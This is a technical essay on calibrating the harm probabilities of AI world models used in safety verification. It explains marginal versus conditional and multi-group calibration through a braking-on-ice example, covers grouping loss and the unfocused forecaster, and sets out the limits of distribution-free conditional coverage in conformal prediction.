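# Marginal, conditional and multi-group calibration of world models in the states where harm occurs

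## Predicted probabilities of harm and what calibration means

A world model gives the probabilities of what happens next, given a state of the world and an action. Engineers use such models to plan the movements of robots and vehicles, and to judge beforehand whether an action is safe enough to take. That judgment usually depends on the predicted probability of some harm, such as a collision or an overdose. Calibration is agreement between predicted probabilities and the frequencies with which the predicted events occur. For example, a forecaster is calibrated at 10 per cent if it rains on about one in ten of the days given a 10 per cent chance of rain. Calibration on average is easy to define and fairly easy to test, but a safety claim may depend on calibration in the particular states where harm happens, which is harder to define and test.

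Many current world models are neural networks that learn from recorded experience. *Towards Safe World Models* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the field, represents such a model as a probability distribution over the next internal state, the next observation, the reward, a safety cost and a variable for events such as a broken constraint, all given the current state and action. The survey distinguishes learned simulators from those that engineers build from physical equations. A physical simulator may carry explicit assumptions about where it is valid, while a learned one carries assumptions about its data and how well it generalises. The survey also argues that safety cannot be inferred from predictive accuracy alone, partly because a planner searching for the best action can favour actions whose outcomes the model predicts too optimistically.

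### The guaranteed-safe AI proposal

Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, proposed a family of approaches that relies heavily on the world model. A guaranteed-safe system has three parts. The world model describes how the AI system affects its surroundings. The safety specification states mathematically which effects are acceptable. The verifier produces a quantitative guarantee, such as a proof or a bound on a probability, that the system satisfies the specification relative to the world model. For a self-driving car, the specification could be a set of driving rules, some of them bounds on probabilities, and the world model could be a set of traffic scenarios with models of the other road users, the road and the weather. Dalrymple and colleagues propose this approach because they think testing alone cannot give high assurance. A million miles without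 an intervention is evidence of a failure rate below one in a million miles only if conditions stay the same. They may not, for instance if human drivers start to drive more aggressively around autonomous cars once they are used to them.

The guarantee holds only relative to the world model. In the formal version of the proposal, a specification assigns a number between 0 and 1 to each pair of a policy (the rule by which the system picks its actions) and a world model, and the verifier computes or estimates that number. The real world does not enter the computation. If the world model gives a harm a probability of one in a million but the harm occurs once in a hundred cases, even a flawless proof will give a worthless bound. Dalrymple and colleagues recognize this problem. They want the world model to represent its own uncertainty, allow it to return a set of distributions instead of a single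 one, and give a simple formula for how a chance of model error at each step weakens the guarantee.

Even with better verification, the result still depends on the world model. On the proposal's scale of verifiers, which runs from 0 to 10, Level 9 is a sound bound, meaning that the true probability of failure, relative to the world model, is at most the computed value. *Efficient and Sound Probabilistic Verification for AI Agents* (Solko-Breslin, Mudrakarta et al., 2026) computes bounds of this type for software agents whose safeguards sometimes fail, such as a detector that sometimes misses personal information. These bounds hold whatever the correlations between the uncertain components, which is an advance on methods that assume independence. But they are still calculated from failure probabilities for the components, and errors in those probabilities carry over to the bounds.

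Dalrymple and colleagues also rank approaches to world modelling by how much safety each would give if it worked. Level 0 uses no explicit world model and leaves assumptions about the world implicit in the training data. Level 1 uses a trained black-box simulator. At Level 2, a machine-learned model generates probabilistic causal models, and people can test it by checking whether it gives enough credence to models that scientists have already proposed. Level 3 uses probabilistic causal models that human experts have fully audited, and Level 4 uses models formally proved to be sound abstractions of physical law. Level 5 uses no world model and requires the specification to hold in every possible world.

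Calibration is most obviously a question about Level 1, where there is little else to go on, but it also applies at higher levels. Dalrymple and colleagues point out that even a perfect model of physical dynamics cannot settle whether a molecule is toxic to humans, because the answer depends on facts about human cells that have to be learned from observation. They also expect a single system to mix levels, with strong models of its own engineering and weaker ones of the people around it. Wherever a probability comes from data, one can ask whether it matches the frequencies.

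Dalrymple is a programme director at ARIA, a British public research agency, whose Safeguarded AI programme supports teams in category theory and formal verification, according to ARIA's *Funded projects*. According to Mint's *‘We will be outcompeted’*, he told The Guardian in January 2026 that the science needed to rely on advanced systems would probably not arrive in time given the economic pressure, and that the next best thing was to control and mitigate the downsides.

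### Notation and marginal calibration

Let $x$ stand for everything recorded about the state and the action. The harm event $Y$ equals 1 if the harm occurs and 0 if it does not. The prediction $f(x)$ is the probability of the harm event that the world model assigns at $x$, and the true conditional probability is

$$f^*(x)=\Pr[Y=1\mid x].$$

For a braking car, $x$ might contain the speed, the distance to the vehicle ahead, the road surface and the braking command, with $Y=1$ if the gap falls below a safe distance. $f^*$ depends on what $x$ records. If the car cannot sense the road surface, $f^*(x)$ is an average over the dry and icy roads that could have given the same readings.

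A model is marginally calibrated if, among all cases that receive the prediction $v$, the harm event occurs with frequency $v$:

$$\Pr[Y=1\mid f(x)=v]=v\quad\text{for every value } v \text{ that } f \text{ takes.}$$

The cases that share a prediction form a level set. Hartline, Hu and Wu (2025), in *A Perfectly Truthful Calibration Measure*, illustrate calibration with a neural network that examines tumours. If the network is calibrated, 40 per cent of the segments to which it gives a 40 per cent chance of malignancy are malignant.

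Real models miss this ideal by some amount. The expected calibration error measures the amount by taking the gap on each level set and weighting it by the share of cases there:

$$\mathrm{ECE}(f)=\sum_v \Pr[f(x)=v]\;\bigl|\Pr[Y=1\mid f(x)=v]-v\bigr|.$$

Suppose a model predicts a harm with probability 0.01 in 80 per cent of cases and 0.10 in the other 20 per cent, and the harm occurs in 2 per cent of the first group and 6 per cent of the second. The gaps between predicted and observed frequencies are 0.01 and 0.04, so the expected calibration error is 0.8 × 0.01 + 0.2 × 0.04 = 0.016.

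*A Unifying Theory of Distance from Calibration* (2022) describes this quantity as the de facto standard in machine learning, but points out the flaw that a tiny change in the predictions can change it a lot. For example, suppose there are two equally common states, and the harm always occurs in the first and never in the second. A model that predicts 0.5 in both has an error of zero. If its predictions shift to 0.51 in the first state and 0.49 in the second, each level set contains a single state, with a gap of 0.49. The error therefore jumps to 0.49, even though the model has become slightly better.

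Calibration is also hard to estimate from data because a neural network may never output exactly the same number twice, so each level set in a sample may hold a single case. The usual remedy is to group similar predictions into bins and compare the average prediction in each bin with the average outcome. *Noisy-Label Calibration with Multiple Unreliable Labels* (2026) warns that opposite errors can cancel out within a bin. For example, suppose a bin from 0 to 0.1 contains equally many predictions of 0.02 and 0.08, but the true frequencies are 0.08 and 0.02 respectively. Both averages are 0.05, so the binned error is zero even though every prediction is wrong by 0.06. Models of rare harms are especially prone to this problem because, with ten equal-width bins, nearly all of their predictions may fall in the lowest one.

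### Two properties with the same name

Statisticians who study forecasts use "marginal calibration" differently, to mean that the average forecast distribution equals the overall distribution of outcomes. For a quantity such as rainfall, *Tail calibration of probabilistic forecasts* (Allen, Koh and colleagues, 2025) explains that the average forecast probability of exceeding any given threshold must equal the overall probability of exceeding it. For a harm event, the condition is $\mathbb{E}[f(x)]=\Pr[Y=1]$. These statisticians use "auto-calibration" for the property defined in the last section, which looks at each predicted value separately. Meteorologists call that property calibration or reliability, according to *The Murphy Decomposition and the Calibration-Resolution Principle* (2020).

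The forecasters' condition is the weaker of the two. *Regression Diagnostics meets Forecast Evaluation* (2021) states that auto-calibration implies it, and Resin, Yang and Gneiting (2026), in *Hierarchies of Calibration*, confirm that the converse fails even for yes-or-no outcomes. For example, the model with predictions of 0.01 and 0.10 has an average prediction of 0.028, which equals the overall frequency of harm, yet it is wrong at both values it predicts.

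Resin and colleagues give another example, which is directly relevant to world models that produce their probabilities by simulation. Someone draws a random sample from the true distribution of outcomes and issues that sample as the forecast. To apply this to a harm event, suppose the true probability is 0.01 in every state and the simulator reproduces it exactly. The world model runs 100 independent simulations of each case and reports the fraction that end in harm. The average report is 0.01, as the forecasters' condition requires. But in about 37 per cent of cases, none of the 100 runs ends in harm, so the model reports zero even though harm follows in 1 per cent of those cases. A perfect simulator can therefore yield miscalibrated probabilities merely because the number of runs is small.

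From here on, marginal calibration means the stronger property, as it does in *The Sample Complexity of Multicalibration* (2026): for every predicted probability, the event occurs with that frequency. Resin and colleagues record another use of the term, for a condition on problems with several classes, but for yes-or-no outcomes the two conditions are the same. They consider auto-calibration hard to check in practice for most kinds of outcome, but not for binary ones, where the forecast is a single number. A world model's probability of a collision can therefore be checked without checking its whole distribution over futures.

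### Calibration without information

A marginally calibrated model can be useless. Suppose that harm occurs in 1 per cent of all cases and that a model predicts 0.01 for every state and action. Its only level set contains every case, and the frequency of harm there is 0.01, so its expected calibration error is zero. But a planner that uses this model gets the same predicted probability of harm for braking hard as for accelerating.

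Calibration is therefore separate from informativeness, which forecasters call resolution. The frequency of harm on a level set is the average of $f^*$ over that set, so a marginally calibrated model predicts the average of $f^*$ on each of its level sets. A model that averages over all states predicts a constant, and one that does no averaging equals $f^*$. Both are marginally calibrated, as are many models between them.

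Hartline and colleagues show that a better model can have a much higher measured calibration error than a worse one. In their example, each person in a sample of size $T$ has a true probability drawn uniformly and independently from between 1/3 and 2/3. A model that always predicts 0.5 gets a measured error that shrinks in proportion to $1/\sqrt{T}$. A model that reports every true probability exactly gets an error of at least 1/3, however large the sample. This is because almost surely no two people share a prediction, so the observed frequency for each prediction is a single outcome, 0 or 1, which is at least 1/3 away from any probability in that range. Binning reduces this effect but doesn't eliminate it. Hartline and colleagues find that, for all the earlier calibration measures they know of, replacing a set of predictions by its average never raises the measured error on any sample.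 Their own measure, which the true probabilities minimise in expectation, avoids this problem. It splits the predictions into two bins at a random threshold, squares the total error in each bin and averages over thresholds. A developer who picks a world model solely because it has the lowest expected calibration error may therefore pick a worse model.

The mean squared difference between prediction and outcome is an older score that does reward information, but it measures calibration poorly because it stays above zero even for a perfectly calibrated model whenever the outcome is uncertain. It also differs little between models when harm is rare. If the probability of harm is 0.02 in half of all states and zero in the other half, predicting 0.01 everywhere gives an expected squared error of 0.0099, and predicting the true probabilities gives 0.0098. The scores differ by only about one per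 cent, although the first model has no information about the states and the second has the right probability in every state.

### Regimes and the braking example

The definition of marginal calibration uses only the prediction and the outcome, not the other information in $x$. Resin and colleagues deliberately consider only notions of this kind, following a principle of the statistician Philip Dawid, and leave aside stronger notions that also account for the circumstances of each case. Those circumstances are often what matters most for safety. For example, someone deciding whether a car may drive in winter needs to know whether its predictions are calibrated on ice.

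A regime is a subset of states and actions defined by information available before the outcome. Braking on ice and braking at night are both regimes. The regime mass is the share of all cases that fall in the regime, or $\Pr[x\in R]$ for a regime $R$. It depends on where and when the cases arise, so braking on ice has a larger mass for a fleet in northern Sweden in January than for one in Sicily. Regimes may overlap, as these two do on icy nights, so their masses need not add up to one. Level sets never overlap, and because they are defined by the model's output, retraining the model changes them but not the regimes.

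For example, a car's world model might predict the probability of violating a safe distance to the vehicle ahead, and give the same prediction, 0.01, in 100,000 braking situations. These situations all belong to one level set. Of them, 99,000 are on dry road, a regime of mass 0.99, and 1,000 are on ice, a regime of mass 0.01. Marginal calibration requires about 1,000 violations in total, but doesn't restrict how many of them happen on ice.

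## Why a model calibrated on average can be wrong in small subsets

Suppose the true probability of a violation is 0.008 in every braking situation on dry road and 0.208 in every one on ice. On average, the 99,000 dry cases then lead to 792 violations and the 1,000 icy cases to 208, for a total of 1,000 violations in 100,000 cases. The prediction of 0.01 matches this overall rate for the level set, so the model is marginally calibrated and its expected calibration error is zero. But it understates the risk on ice by a factor of about 21. A planner that rejects any action with a predicted risk above 0.05 will accept the action in all 1,000 icy cases, although the true risk is about four times its limit.

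Classification accuracy doesn't reveal the problem either. The chance of a violation is below 50 per cent on both surfaces, so the best yes-or-no answer is always "no violation". The model gives that answer and is right 99 per cent of the time, the highest accuracy possible with the same information. *Beyond calibration* (Perez-Lebel, Le Morvan and Varoquaux, 2022) gives a similar example of a calibrated classifier that has the best possible accuracy even though its probabilities are wrong everywhere. This is possible because the best accuracy only requires each predicted probability to be on the same side of the decision threshold as the true one.

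### How the errors cancel

On dry road the prediction is too high by 0.002, and on ice it is too low by 0.198. Marginal calibration weights each error by the share of cases it affects, and the two then cancel:

$$0.99\times 0.002-0.01\times 0.198=0.00198-0.00198=0.$$

More generally, suppose the true rate exceeds the prediction by $d$ in a share $s$ of a level set. The model is still calibrated on that level set if the true rate in the remaining cases is below the prediction by $sd/(1-s)$ on average. When $s$ is 1 per cent, this offsetting error is only $d/99$.

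A model calibrated on average can also be wrong in large subsets. In an example from Perez-Lebel and colleagues, a calibrated classifier gives each person in a group a 60 per cent chance of cancer, and 60 per cent of them have it. But the group could consist of two equally large subgroups, one in which everyone has cancer and another in which only 20 per cent do, since the average would still be 60 per cent.

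The variation of $f^*$ within level sets has a name, the grouping loss. For the squared difference between prediction and outcome, let $c(x)$ be the frequency of harm on the level set that contains $x$. The expected score then splits into three parts:

$$\mathbb{E}[(f-Y)^2]=\underbrace{\mathbb{E}[(f-c)^2]}_{\text{calibration}}+\underbrace{\mathbb{E}[(c-f^*)^2]}_{\text{grouping}}+\underbrace{\mathbb{E}[f^*(1-f^*)]}_{\text{irreducible}}.$$

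In the braking example, the calibration part is zero, the grouping loss is 0.000396 and the irreducible part is 0.009504, for a total of 0.0099. The twentyfold error on ice therefore accounts for 4 per cent of the score.

Recalibration, which replaces each predicted value with a corrected one, cannot remove the grouping loss, because two cases that share a prediction before the correction still share one afterwards. Here it would change nothing, since 0.01 is already the right average. *Reconfidencing LLMs from the Grouping Loss Perspective* (2024) reports the same problem in the confidence scores of language models, which can be calibrated overall but far off for certain types of question.

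Perez-Lebel and colleagues show that dividing a level set into regions and comparing their outcome frequencies can detect part of the grouping loss. For instance, a level set with a prediction of 0.7 might split into regions with frequencies of 0.6 and 0.8. This gives a lower bound on the loss because it misses any variation within the regions. In the braking example, splitting the cases by road surface would detect the whole loss, but splitting them by day and night would detect none of it if ice were equally common in both. A split that shows no difference is therefore weak evidence that a model is right.

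The cancellation depends on the shares, so it also fails when the shares change. Suppose the same cars move to a colder region where 20 per cent of these braking situations are on ice. The frequency of violations becomes 0.8 × 0.008 + 0.2 × 0.208 = 0.048, almost five times the prediction, although neither the model nor the risk on either surface has changed. This is covariate shift, where the mix of cases changes but the relation between $x$ and $Y$ does not. *Bridging Multicalibration and Out-of-distribution Generalization Beyond Covariate Shift* (Wu, Liu and colleagues, 2024) describes ordinary calibration as a marginal guarantee that does not extend to sub-populations.

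### What calibration on average does bound

Marginal calibration does limit the risk in a subset, though often not by much. Take a subset that makes up a share $s$ of the level set with prediction $v$. Let $r$ be the true rate of harm in the subset and $r'$ the rate in the rest of the level set. Calibration requires

$$v=s\,r+(1-s)\,r'\;\ge\; s\,r,\qquad\text{so}\qquad r\le \frac{v}{s}.$$

The inequality holds because $r'$ cannot be negative, and the bound is reached when all the harm falls in the subset. For ice the bound is 0.01/0.01 = 1, which is uninformative because every probability is at most 1. A marginally calibrated model could predict 0.01 even if every braking event on ice ended in a violation and none on dry road did.

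The bound is useful for large subsets. If half of the level set were on ice, the rate there could be at most 0.02. The bound is also useful when $v$ is very small, provided the calibration is equally precise. With a prediction of one in a million, the rate in a subset that makes up 1 per cent of the level set is at most one in ten thousand. But if the frequency on the level set may exceed the prediction by up to 0.001, the bound becomes (0.000001 + 0.001)/0.01, or about 0.1, and an even smaller prediction would barely lower it.

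A limit on the average absolute error would be much stronger, because absolute errors cannot cancel. Suppose $\mathbb{E}|f-f^*|\le\varepsilon$, and let $R$ be a regime of mass $\gamma$. The cases in $R$ cannot contribute more than the whole error, so

$$\bigl|\mathbb{E}[f-f^*\mid x\in R]\bigr|\;\le\;\frac{\mathbb{E}\bigl[|f-f^*|\,\mathbf{1}_{x\in R}\bigr]}{\gamma}\;\le\;\frac{\varepsilon}{\gamma}.$$

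In the braking example $\varepsilon$ is 0.00396, so the bias on ice is at most 0.396. Its actual size is 0.198, half the bound, because a marginally calibrated model overestimates as much in total as it underestimates, and here the overestimates are all on dry road. For this bound to guarantee a bias of at most 0.01 on ice, the average absolute error would have to be at most 0.0001.

Barber, Candès and colleagues (2020), in *The limits of distribution-free conditional predictive inference*, apply the same argument to prediction sets, which are ranges of values meant to contain the outcome. A set's coverage is the probability that it does. With 95 per cent coverage overall, a doctor's prediction sets could miss the outcome for every patient under 25, provided those patients are no more than 5 per cent of the total. Raising overall coverage to 99.5 per cent would limit misses to at most 5 per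 cent of cases in any subset that holds a tenth of the population. Barber and colleagues consider this remedy unsatisfactory because it generally makes the sets extremely wide.

The $\varepsilon/\gamma$ bound is hard to apply in practice because nobody observes $f^*$. Each recorded case includes only whether harm occurred, and the probability of harm at every state cannot be determined from data alone. The expected calibration error cannot replace $\mathbb{E}|f-f^*|$ because it averages the errors within each level set before taking absolute values, so it is never larger and can be far smaller. In the braking example it is zero, and using it as $\varepsilon$ would wrongly imply that the model is unbiased on ice.

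### The ladder of information sets

The notions of calibration used so far differ in the information they condition on. Allen and colleagues define calibration relative to an arbitrary information set, which may contain nothing, the forecast itself, or more than the forecast. For a harm event, this gives a series of increasingly strict conditions.

| Information given | Condition | Braking example |
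|---|---|---|
| Nothing | The average prediction equals the overall frequency of harm | Holds: both are 0.01 |
| The forecast | Among cases with prediction $v$, harm has frequency $v$ | Holds: 1,000 violations in 100,000 cases |
| The forecast and the regime | The same, counting only cases in the regime | Fails: 0.008 on dry road and 0.208 on ice |
| Everything in $x$ | $f(x)=f^*(x)$ | Fails in every case |

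Each condition implies the ones above it, because a frequency that is right in every part is also right on average over the parts. The second row is marginal calibration, which forecasters call auto-calibration. Resin and colleagues note that it is the strongest condition that can be stated using only the forecast and the outcome.

If a log contains only predictions and outcomes, no statistical method can determine from it whether violations were spread evenly over all cases or concentrated on ice. Either way, the log would contain 100,000 predictions of 0.01 and about 1,000 violations. To distinguish the two situations, the log must also contain the road surface, or something that reveals it.

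### The unfocused forecaster

Many world models predict a full distribution for a quantity, such as the gap to the vehicle ahead, and derive the probability of harm from it. The standard check on such forecasts uses the probability integral transform (PIT), the probability that the forecast assigned to values at or below the one observed. If the forecasts are right, the outcome falls below the forecast median in half of cases, below the 10 per cent quantile in a tenth, and so on, so the PIT values are uniformly distributed between 0 and 1.

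*Probabilistic forecasts, calibration and sharpness* (Gneiting, Balabdaoui and Raftery, 2007) shows that forecasts can pass this check even when every one of them is wrong. In each case of its simulation, the state is a number $\mu$ drawn from a standard normal distribution, and the outcome is normal with mean $\mu$ and variance 1. The "unfocused forecaster" knows $\mu$, but forecasts an equal mixture of the true distribution and a copy shifted by one unit, up or down at random. The mean of every forecast is therefore off by half a unit. Over 10,000 cases, the histogram of PIT values is still essentially flat, like that of a forecaster who always gives the true distribution.

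The proof is short. Measure outcomes from $\mu$, and let $\Phi(x)$ be the probability that a standard normal variable is at most $x$. The forecast probability of an outcome at or below $x$ is

$$\Phi_+(x)=\tfrac12\{\Phi(x)+\Phi(x-1)\}\quad\text{or}\quad \Phi_-(x)=\tfrac12\{\Phi(x)+\Phi(x+1)\},$$

depending on whether the shift is up or down. Pick any $x$ and let $p=\Phi_+(x)$. Since $\Phi_-(x-1)$ is the same number, the forecast's $p$-quantile is at $x$ after an upward shift and at $x-1$ after a downward one. The outcome really falls below these points with probabilities $\Phi(x)$ and $\Phi(x-1)$, whose average is $p$. At $x=0$, for example, the outcome falls below the forecast's 33 per cent quantile in 50 per cent of cases after an upward shift and in 16 per cent after a downward one. The average is the required 33 per cent.

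These errors would matter for safety. Suppose harm occurs when the outcome is below −2. In a state with $\mu=0$, the true probability of harm is 0.023. In the half of cases with an upward shift, the forecaster gives 0.012, about half the true value. In the other half, with a downward shift, it gives 0.091, about four times the true value.

*Cross-calibration of probabilistic forecasts* (2015) proves that this forecaster's PIT values stay uniform even among cases with the same $\mu$, because upward and downward shifts are equally common there too. Sorting the cases by state would therefore not reveal the error, and the information set has to include the forecast itself. *Combining Predictive Distributions* (2011) shows that the forecasts are not the correct distributions for any information set. The forecaster's problem is therefore more than missing information, unlike that of a model that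 cannot distinguish ice from dry road.

For yes-or-no outcomes, passing the PIT check is equivalent to auto-calibration, according to *Regression Diagnostics meets Forecast Evaluation*. The unfocused forecaster fails if a developer tests only its probabilities of harm, meaning outcomes below −2, because its average forecast is about 10 per cent and such outcomes occur in about 8 per cent of all cases. The braking model still passes, because its errors cancel among cases with the same prediction.

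### Why harm tends to fall in these subsets

Within a level set, the subsets where the model understates the risk account for more than their share of the harm, and those where it overstates the risk account for less. A subset with share $s$ and true rate $r$ accounts for a fraction $sr/v$ of the harm on the level set. Its share of the harm is therefore $r/v$ times its share of the cases, and $r/v$ is also the factor by which the model understates the risk. Ice, for example, accounts for 1 per cent of the braking cases but 20.8 per cent of the violations.

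Such subsets are often small because people avoid danger. Drivers stay at home when the roads are icy, and operators keep machines away from conditions they know are hazardous, so the logs that train a world model contain few examples of these situations. In a log of 1,000 braking situations with the same mix as before, about ten would be on ice, and about two of those would end in a violation. A learning method that guards against overfitting may reasonably treat two violations as noise and predict a violation rate on ice close to the overall average.

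The usual training objective adds to the problem. *Low-Degree Multicalibration* (Gopalan, Kim and colleagues, 2022) notes that models are typically trained to minimise expected loss over the entire population and can be less accurate on subpopulations. If ice makes up 1% of cases and dry road the rest, a change that lowers the average squared error on dry road by 0.001 reduces the overall loss even if it raises the error on ice by 0.09. A model with limited capacity will tend to use that capacity to fit the common cases.

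Better scoring rules offer limited help with extreme outcomes. A proper scoring rule gives the true distribution the best expected score, but Allen and colleagues cite a result that no such rule can distinguish the true distribution from a forecast with incorrect tail behaviour. They extend this result to whole classes of scoring rules and show that the standard notions of calibration do not in general guarantee calibration in the tail. Tail errors are more dangerous because planners tend to favour over-optimistic predictions.

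### Whether a sharper model would help

A sharper braking model, meaning one whose predictions are more specific, could solve the problem by predicting 0.008 on dry road and 0.208 on ice. Theory partly supports this solution. Holzmann and Eulert (2014) prove in *The role of the information set for forecasting* that when forecasts are correct for the information they use, adding information never worsens the expected score and improves it whenever the forecasts change. Adding the road surface would lower the braking model's expected squared error from 0.0099 to 0.009504.

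But a model can become sharper by using other information. Suppose the risk also depends on whether another car has just cut in, which happens in 5 per cent of cases on either surface. A new model detects cut-ins but not ice, and predicts a risk of 0.105 after a cut-in and 0.005 otherwise.

| Situation | Cases | Violations | True rate | Prediction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cut-in, dry | 4,950 | 500 | 0.101 | 0.105 |
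| Cut-in, ice | 50 | 25 | 0.500 | 0.105 |
| No cut-in, dry | 94,050 | 292 | 0.003 | 0.005 |
| No cut-in, ice | 950 | 183 | 0.193 | 0.005 |

The new model is marginally calibrated, since 525 violations follow the 5,000 cut-ins and 475 occur in the other 95,000 cases. Its expected squared error is 0.009425, lower than that of the model that uses only the road surface. But its average prediction on ice is still 0.01, and for icy cases without a cut-in it now understates the risk by a factor of almost 40. A developer who chose between the two models by expected squared error would pick the one that is miscalibrated on ice.

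A sharper model fixes the problem if its new information separates the dangerous regime from the rest, or if its predictions are close enough to $f^*$ everywhere. The second condition is hard to meet. If the expected squared distance $\mathbb{E}[(f-f^*)^2]$ is $g$, the bias on a regime of mass $\gamma$ is at most $\sqrt{g/\gamma}$. To guarantee a bias of at most 0.01 on ice this way, $g$ must be at most one millionth, while the score itself is about 0.0095. The developer also doesn't know how low the score can go. As Perez-Lebel and colleagues point out, a model that scores 0.15 may predict the true probabilities or be far from them, depending on how much of the outcome is random.

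The theorem also assumes that the model uses its extra information correctly. A network that receives a signal from a road-surface sensor may still learn the wrong rate from a handful of icy examples. *Reliability, Sufficiency, and the Decomposition of Proper Scores* (2008) states that there is no general rule for how the score will rank two unreliable forecasts, even if one contains all the information in the other. If no sensor records the road surface, the model cannot reliably distinguish icy cases from the others, however much it is trained.

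Gneiting and colleagues advise forecasters to maximise sharpness subject to calibration. They conjecture that this would lead to the true distributions if the calibration requirement were strong enough, but none of the three main notions of calibration they study is sufficient on its own. As a stronger requirement, they suggest calibration on many subsequences of the cases as well as on the whole sequence.

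## Calibration at every single state and why data alone cannot certify it

The last row of the ladder above requires the prediction to be right in every state. A world model has full conditional calibration if $f(x)=f^*(x)$ at almost every $x$, meaning that the states where the two differ have total probability zero. Such a model is calibrated on ice, at night and in every other regime with positive probability. It also stays calibrated if common states become rare or rare ones common, as long as the risk in each state stays the same. But a log records outcomes, not $f^*(x)$, so if no state occurs twice, a developer has only a single 0 or 1 to check the prediction against in each logged state.

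### Two worlds that produce the same data

Suppose a model that predicts a risk of 0.01 in every state could be operating in either of two worlds. In the uniform world, the true probability of harm is 0.01 everywhere, so the model has full conditional calibration. In the patchy world, harm is certain in about 1 per cent of states and impossible in the rest, and the dangerous states follow no pattern. We can construct a patchy world by dividing the states into $N$ tiny cells of equal probability and making each cell permanently dangerous with probability 0.01. The model's prediction is then wrong everywhere, too low by 0.99 in the dangerous cells and too high by 0.01 in the safe ones.

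Now take a log of $n$ cases. In the uniform world, each case ends in harm with probability 0.01, independently of the others. The same is true in the patchy world as long as no two cases fall in the same cell, because each outcome then depends on a cell about which the other cases reveal nothing. The logs can therefore differ in distribution only through repeated cells, and the chance that any two of the $n$ cases share a cell is at most $n^2/(2N)$. For any test that accepts or rejects the model on the basis of the log, it follows that

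$$\Bigl|\Pr_{\text{uniform}}[\text{accept}]-\Pr_{\text{patchy}}[\text{accept}]\Bigr|\le\frac{n^2}{2N},$$

where the second probability is an average over the random choice of dangerous cells. A test that accepts the model 95 per cent of the time when it is right everywhere will also accept it about 95 per cent of the time when it is wrong everywhere.

If the states are continuous, $N$ can be as large as one likes. Digital sensors produce finitely many readings, but this makes little difference. Ten sensors with 1,000 possible readings each give $10^{30}$ combinations. If these were equally likely, the chance that any combination repeats would be below $10^{-18}$ in a log of a million cases and below $10^{-12}$ in a log of a billion.

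For a single decision, the patchy world is harmless, since nobody can avoid dangers that follow no pattern, and 0.01 is the best prediction anyone could make from the log. Patchiness matters when the decision is repeated. Suppose a robot arm makes the same movement 10,000 times a day, always within one cell. It causes about 100 accidents a day in the uniform world, but either none or 10,000 in a patchy world. The dangerous states may also follow a pattern too intricate for the log to reveal, which an engineer would see at once after measuring the right extra quantity.

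### Prediction sets at every state

The best-known theorems of this kind are about prediction sets. A procedure takes a log and a new state $x$ and returns a set $\hat C(x)$ that should contain the outcome. Its guarantee is distribution-free if it holds whatever distribution the cases come from. Conformal prediction methods give such a guarantee on average over cases. The common "split" version fits a model on part of the log, measures its errors on the rest, and makes the sets just wide enough to cover most of those errors.

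*Distribution Free Prediction Bands* (Lei and Wasserman, 2012) shows how coverage on average can fail in rare states. In its example, $X$ and $Y$ are independent standard normal variables, so $X$ carries no information about $Y$ and the prediction interval should be the same for every $x$. But the smallest region of the plane that contains 90 per cent of cases is a disc, and its vertical slices get shorter away from the centre. The slice at $x=0$ contains the outcome about 97 per cent of the time, and the slice at $x=2$ only 56 per cent of the time. About 3 per cent of cases have an $x$ beyond the edge of the disc, and their outcomes are never covered. The smallest region leaves out these rare states because including them would add as much area as including common states, but would cover far fewer cases.

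The obvious remedy is to require coverage of at least $1-\alpha$ at almost every $x$, under every distribution. Lei and Wasserman prove that this is impossible to achieve usefully at any state that is not an atom, an atom being a state with a positive probability of its own. Vovk (2012), in *Conditional validity of inductive conformal predictors*, gives a version of the result for intervals and for classification. For a numerical outcome, any procedure that meets the requirement must satisfy

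$$\Pr\bigl[\hat C(x)\text{ has infinite length}\bigr]\ge 1-\alpha$$

at almost every state that is not an atom. The expected length is therefore infinite as well.

The proof alters the outcomes in a set of states that almost certainly do not appear in the log. Suppose a procedure guarantees 95 per cent coverage at every state, but in some set of non-atomic states its prediction sets are shorter than a fixed length $C$ with a probability clearly above 5 per cent. Within that set, there is a subset $E$ so improbable that the log almost certainly contains no case from it. For example, if the log has a million cases and $E$ has a probability of one in a billion, the log contains no case from $E$ with probability 0.999. Now suppose the world is changed only inside $E$, so that outcomes there are spread evenly over a range vastly longer than $C$. The log almost certainly looks the same as before,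 so the procedure still returns short sets in $E$ more than 5 per cent of the time. A short set almost never contains an outcome from so wide a range, so the procedure misses more than 5 per cent of outcomes in $E$, which contradicts its guarantee.

For a yes-or-no outcome, Vovk's proof makes a single answer certain inside $E$, so a valid procedure must include each answer with probability at least $1-\alpha$. Even at a state where harm never happens, a procedure with 95 per cent coverage must list harm as a possible outcome at least 95 per cent of the time. A procedure can meet this requirement without using the data, by returning both answers with probability 0.95 and the empty set otherwise.

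Another guarantee with a similar name, training-conditional coverage, is achievable. Average coverage is also averaged over possible logs, and Bian and Barber (2023) point out in *Training-conditional coverage for distribution-free predictive inference* that 95 per cent coverage could in the worst case mean full coverage after 95 per cent of logs and none after the other 5 per cent. Vovk shows that split conformal prediction avoids this outcome. With 1,000 cases held out to measure errors and a target of 5 per cent misses, the true miss rate is at most about 9 per cent for at least 95 per cent of logs. But that miss rate is still an average over states, so all the misses could be on ice.

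### Coverage on every regime above a minimum mass

A safety case might not need coverage in every state if it had coverage in every regime that is not too rare. Barber and colleagues study this weaker requirement. For a minimum mass $\delta$, they ask for

$$\Pr\bigl[Y\in\hat C(x)\mid x\in R\bigr]\ge 1-\alpha\quad\text{for every regime } R \text{ with } \Pr[x\in R]\ge\delta,$$

again under every distribution. With $\delta=1$ this is coverage on average, and as $\delta$ shrinks to zero it approaches coverage at every state.

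The previous section's remedy, a stricter target for average coverage, trivially satisfies this requirement. A procedure that misses at most a share $\alpha\delta$ of all outcomes misses at most a share $\alpha$ in any regime of mass $\delta$ or more. The table gives the overall coverage this requires for $\alpha=0.05$ and two examples of how it enlarges the prediction sets. The first is the half-width, in standard deviations, of the interval for a normally distributed outcome whose distribution is known. The second is how often the set must include harm when the risk of a harm event is 0.01 in every state.

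| Minimum mass $\delta$ | Overall coverage | Half-width, normal outcome | Sets that must include harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 95% | 1.96 | none |
| 0.1 | 99.5% | 2.81 | 50% |
| 0.001 | 99.995% | 4.06 | 99.5% |

For the normal outcome, the widest interval is only about twice as wide as the narrowest. Intervals widen much more when extreme outcomes are common. For a Cauchy distribution, a standard heavy-tailed example, the half-width rises from about 13 to 127 and then to about 12,700. For the harm event, the sets become uninformative. At 95 per cent coverage the set can always be "no harm", which is right in 99 per cent of cases, but at 99.995 per cent it must almost always contain both answers. Split conformal prediction at 99.995 per cent also needs at least 19,999 held-out cases to produce finite intervals.

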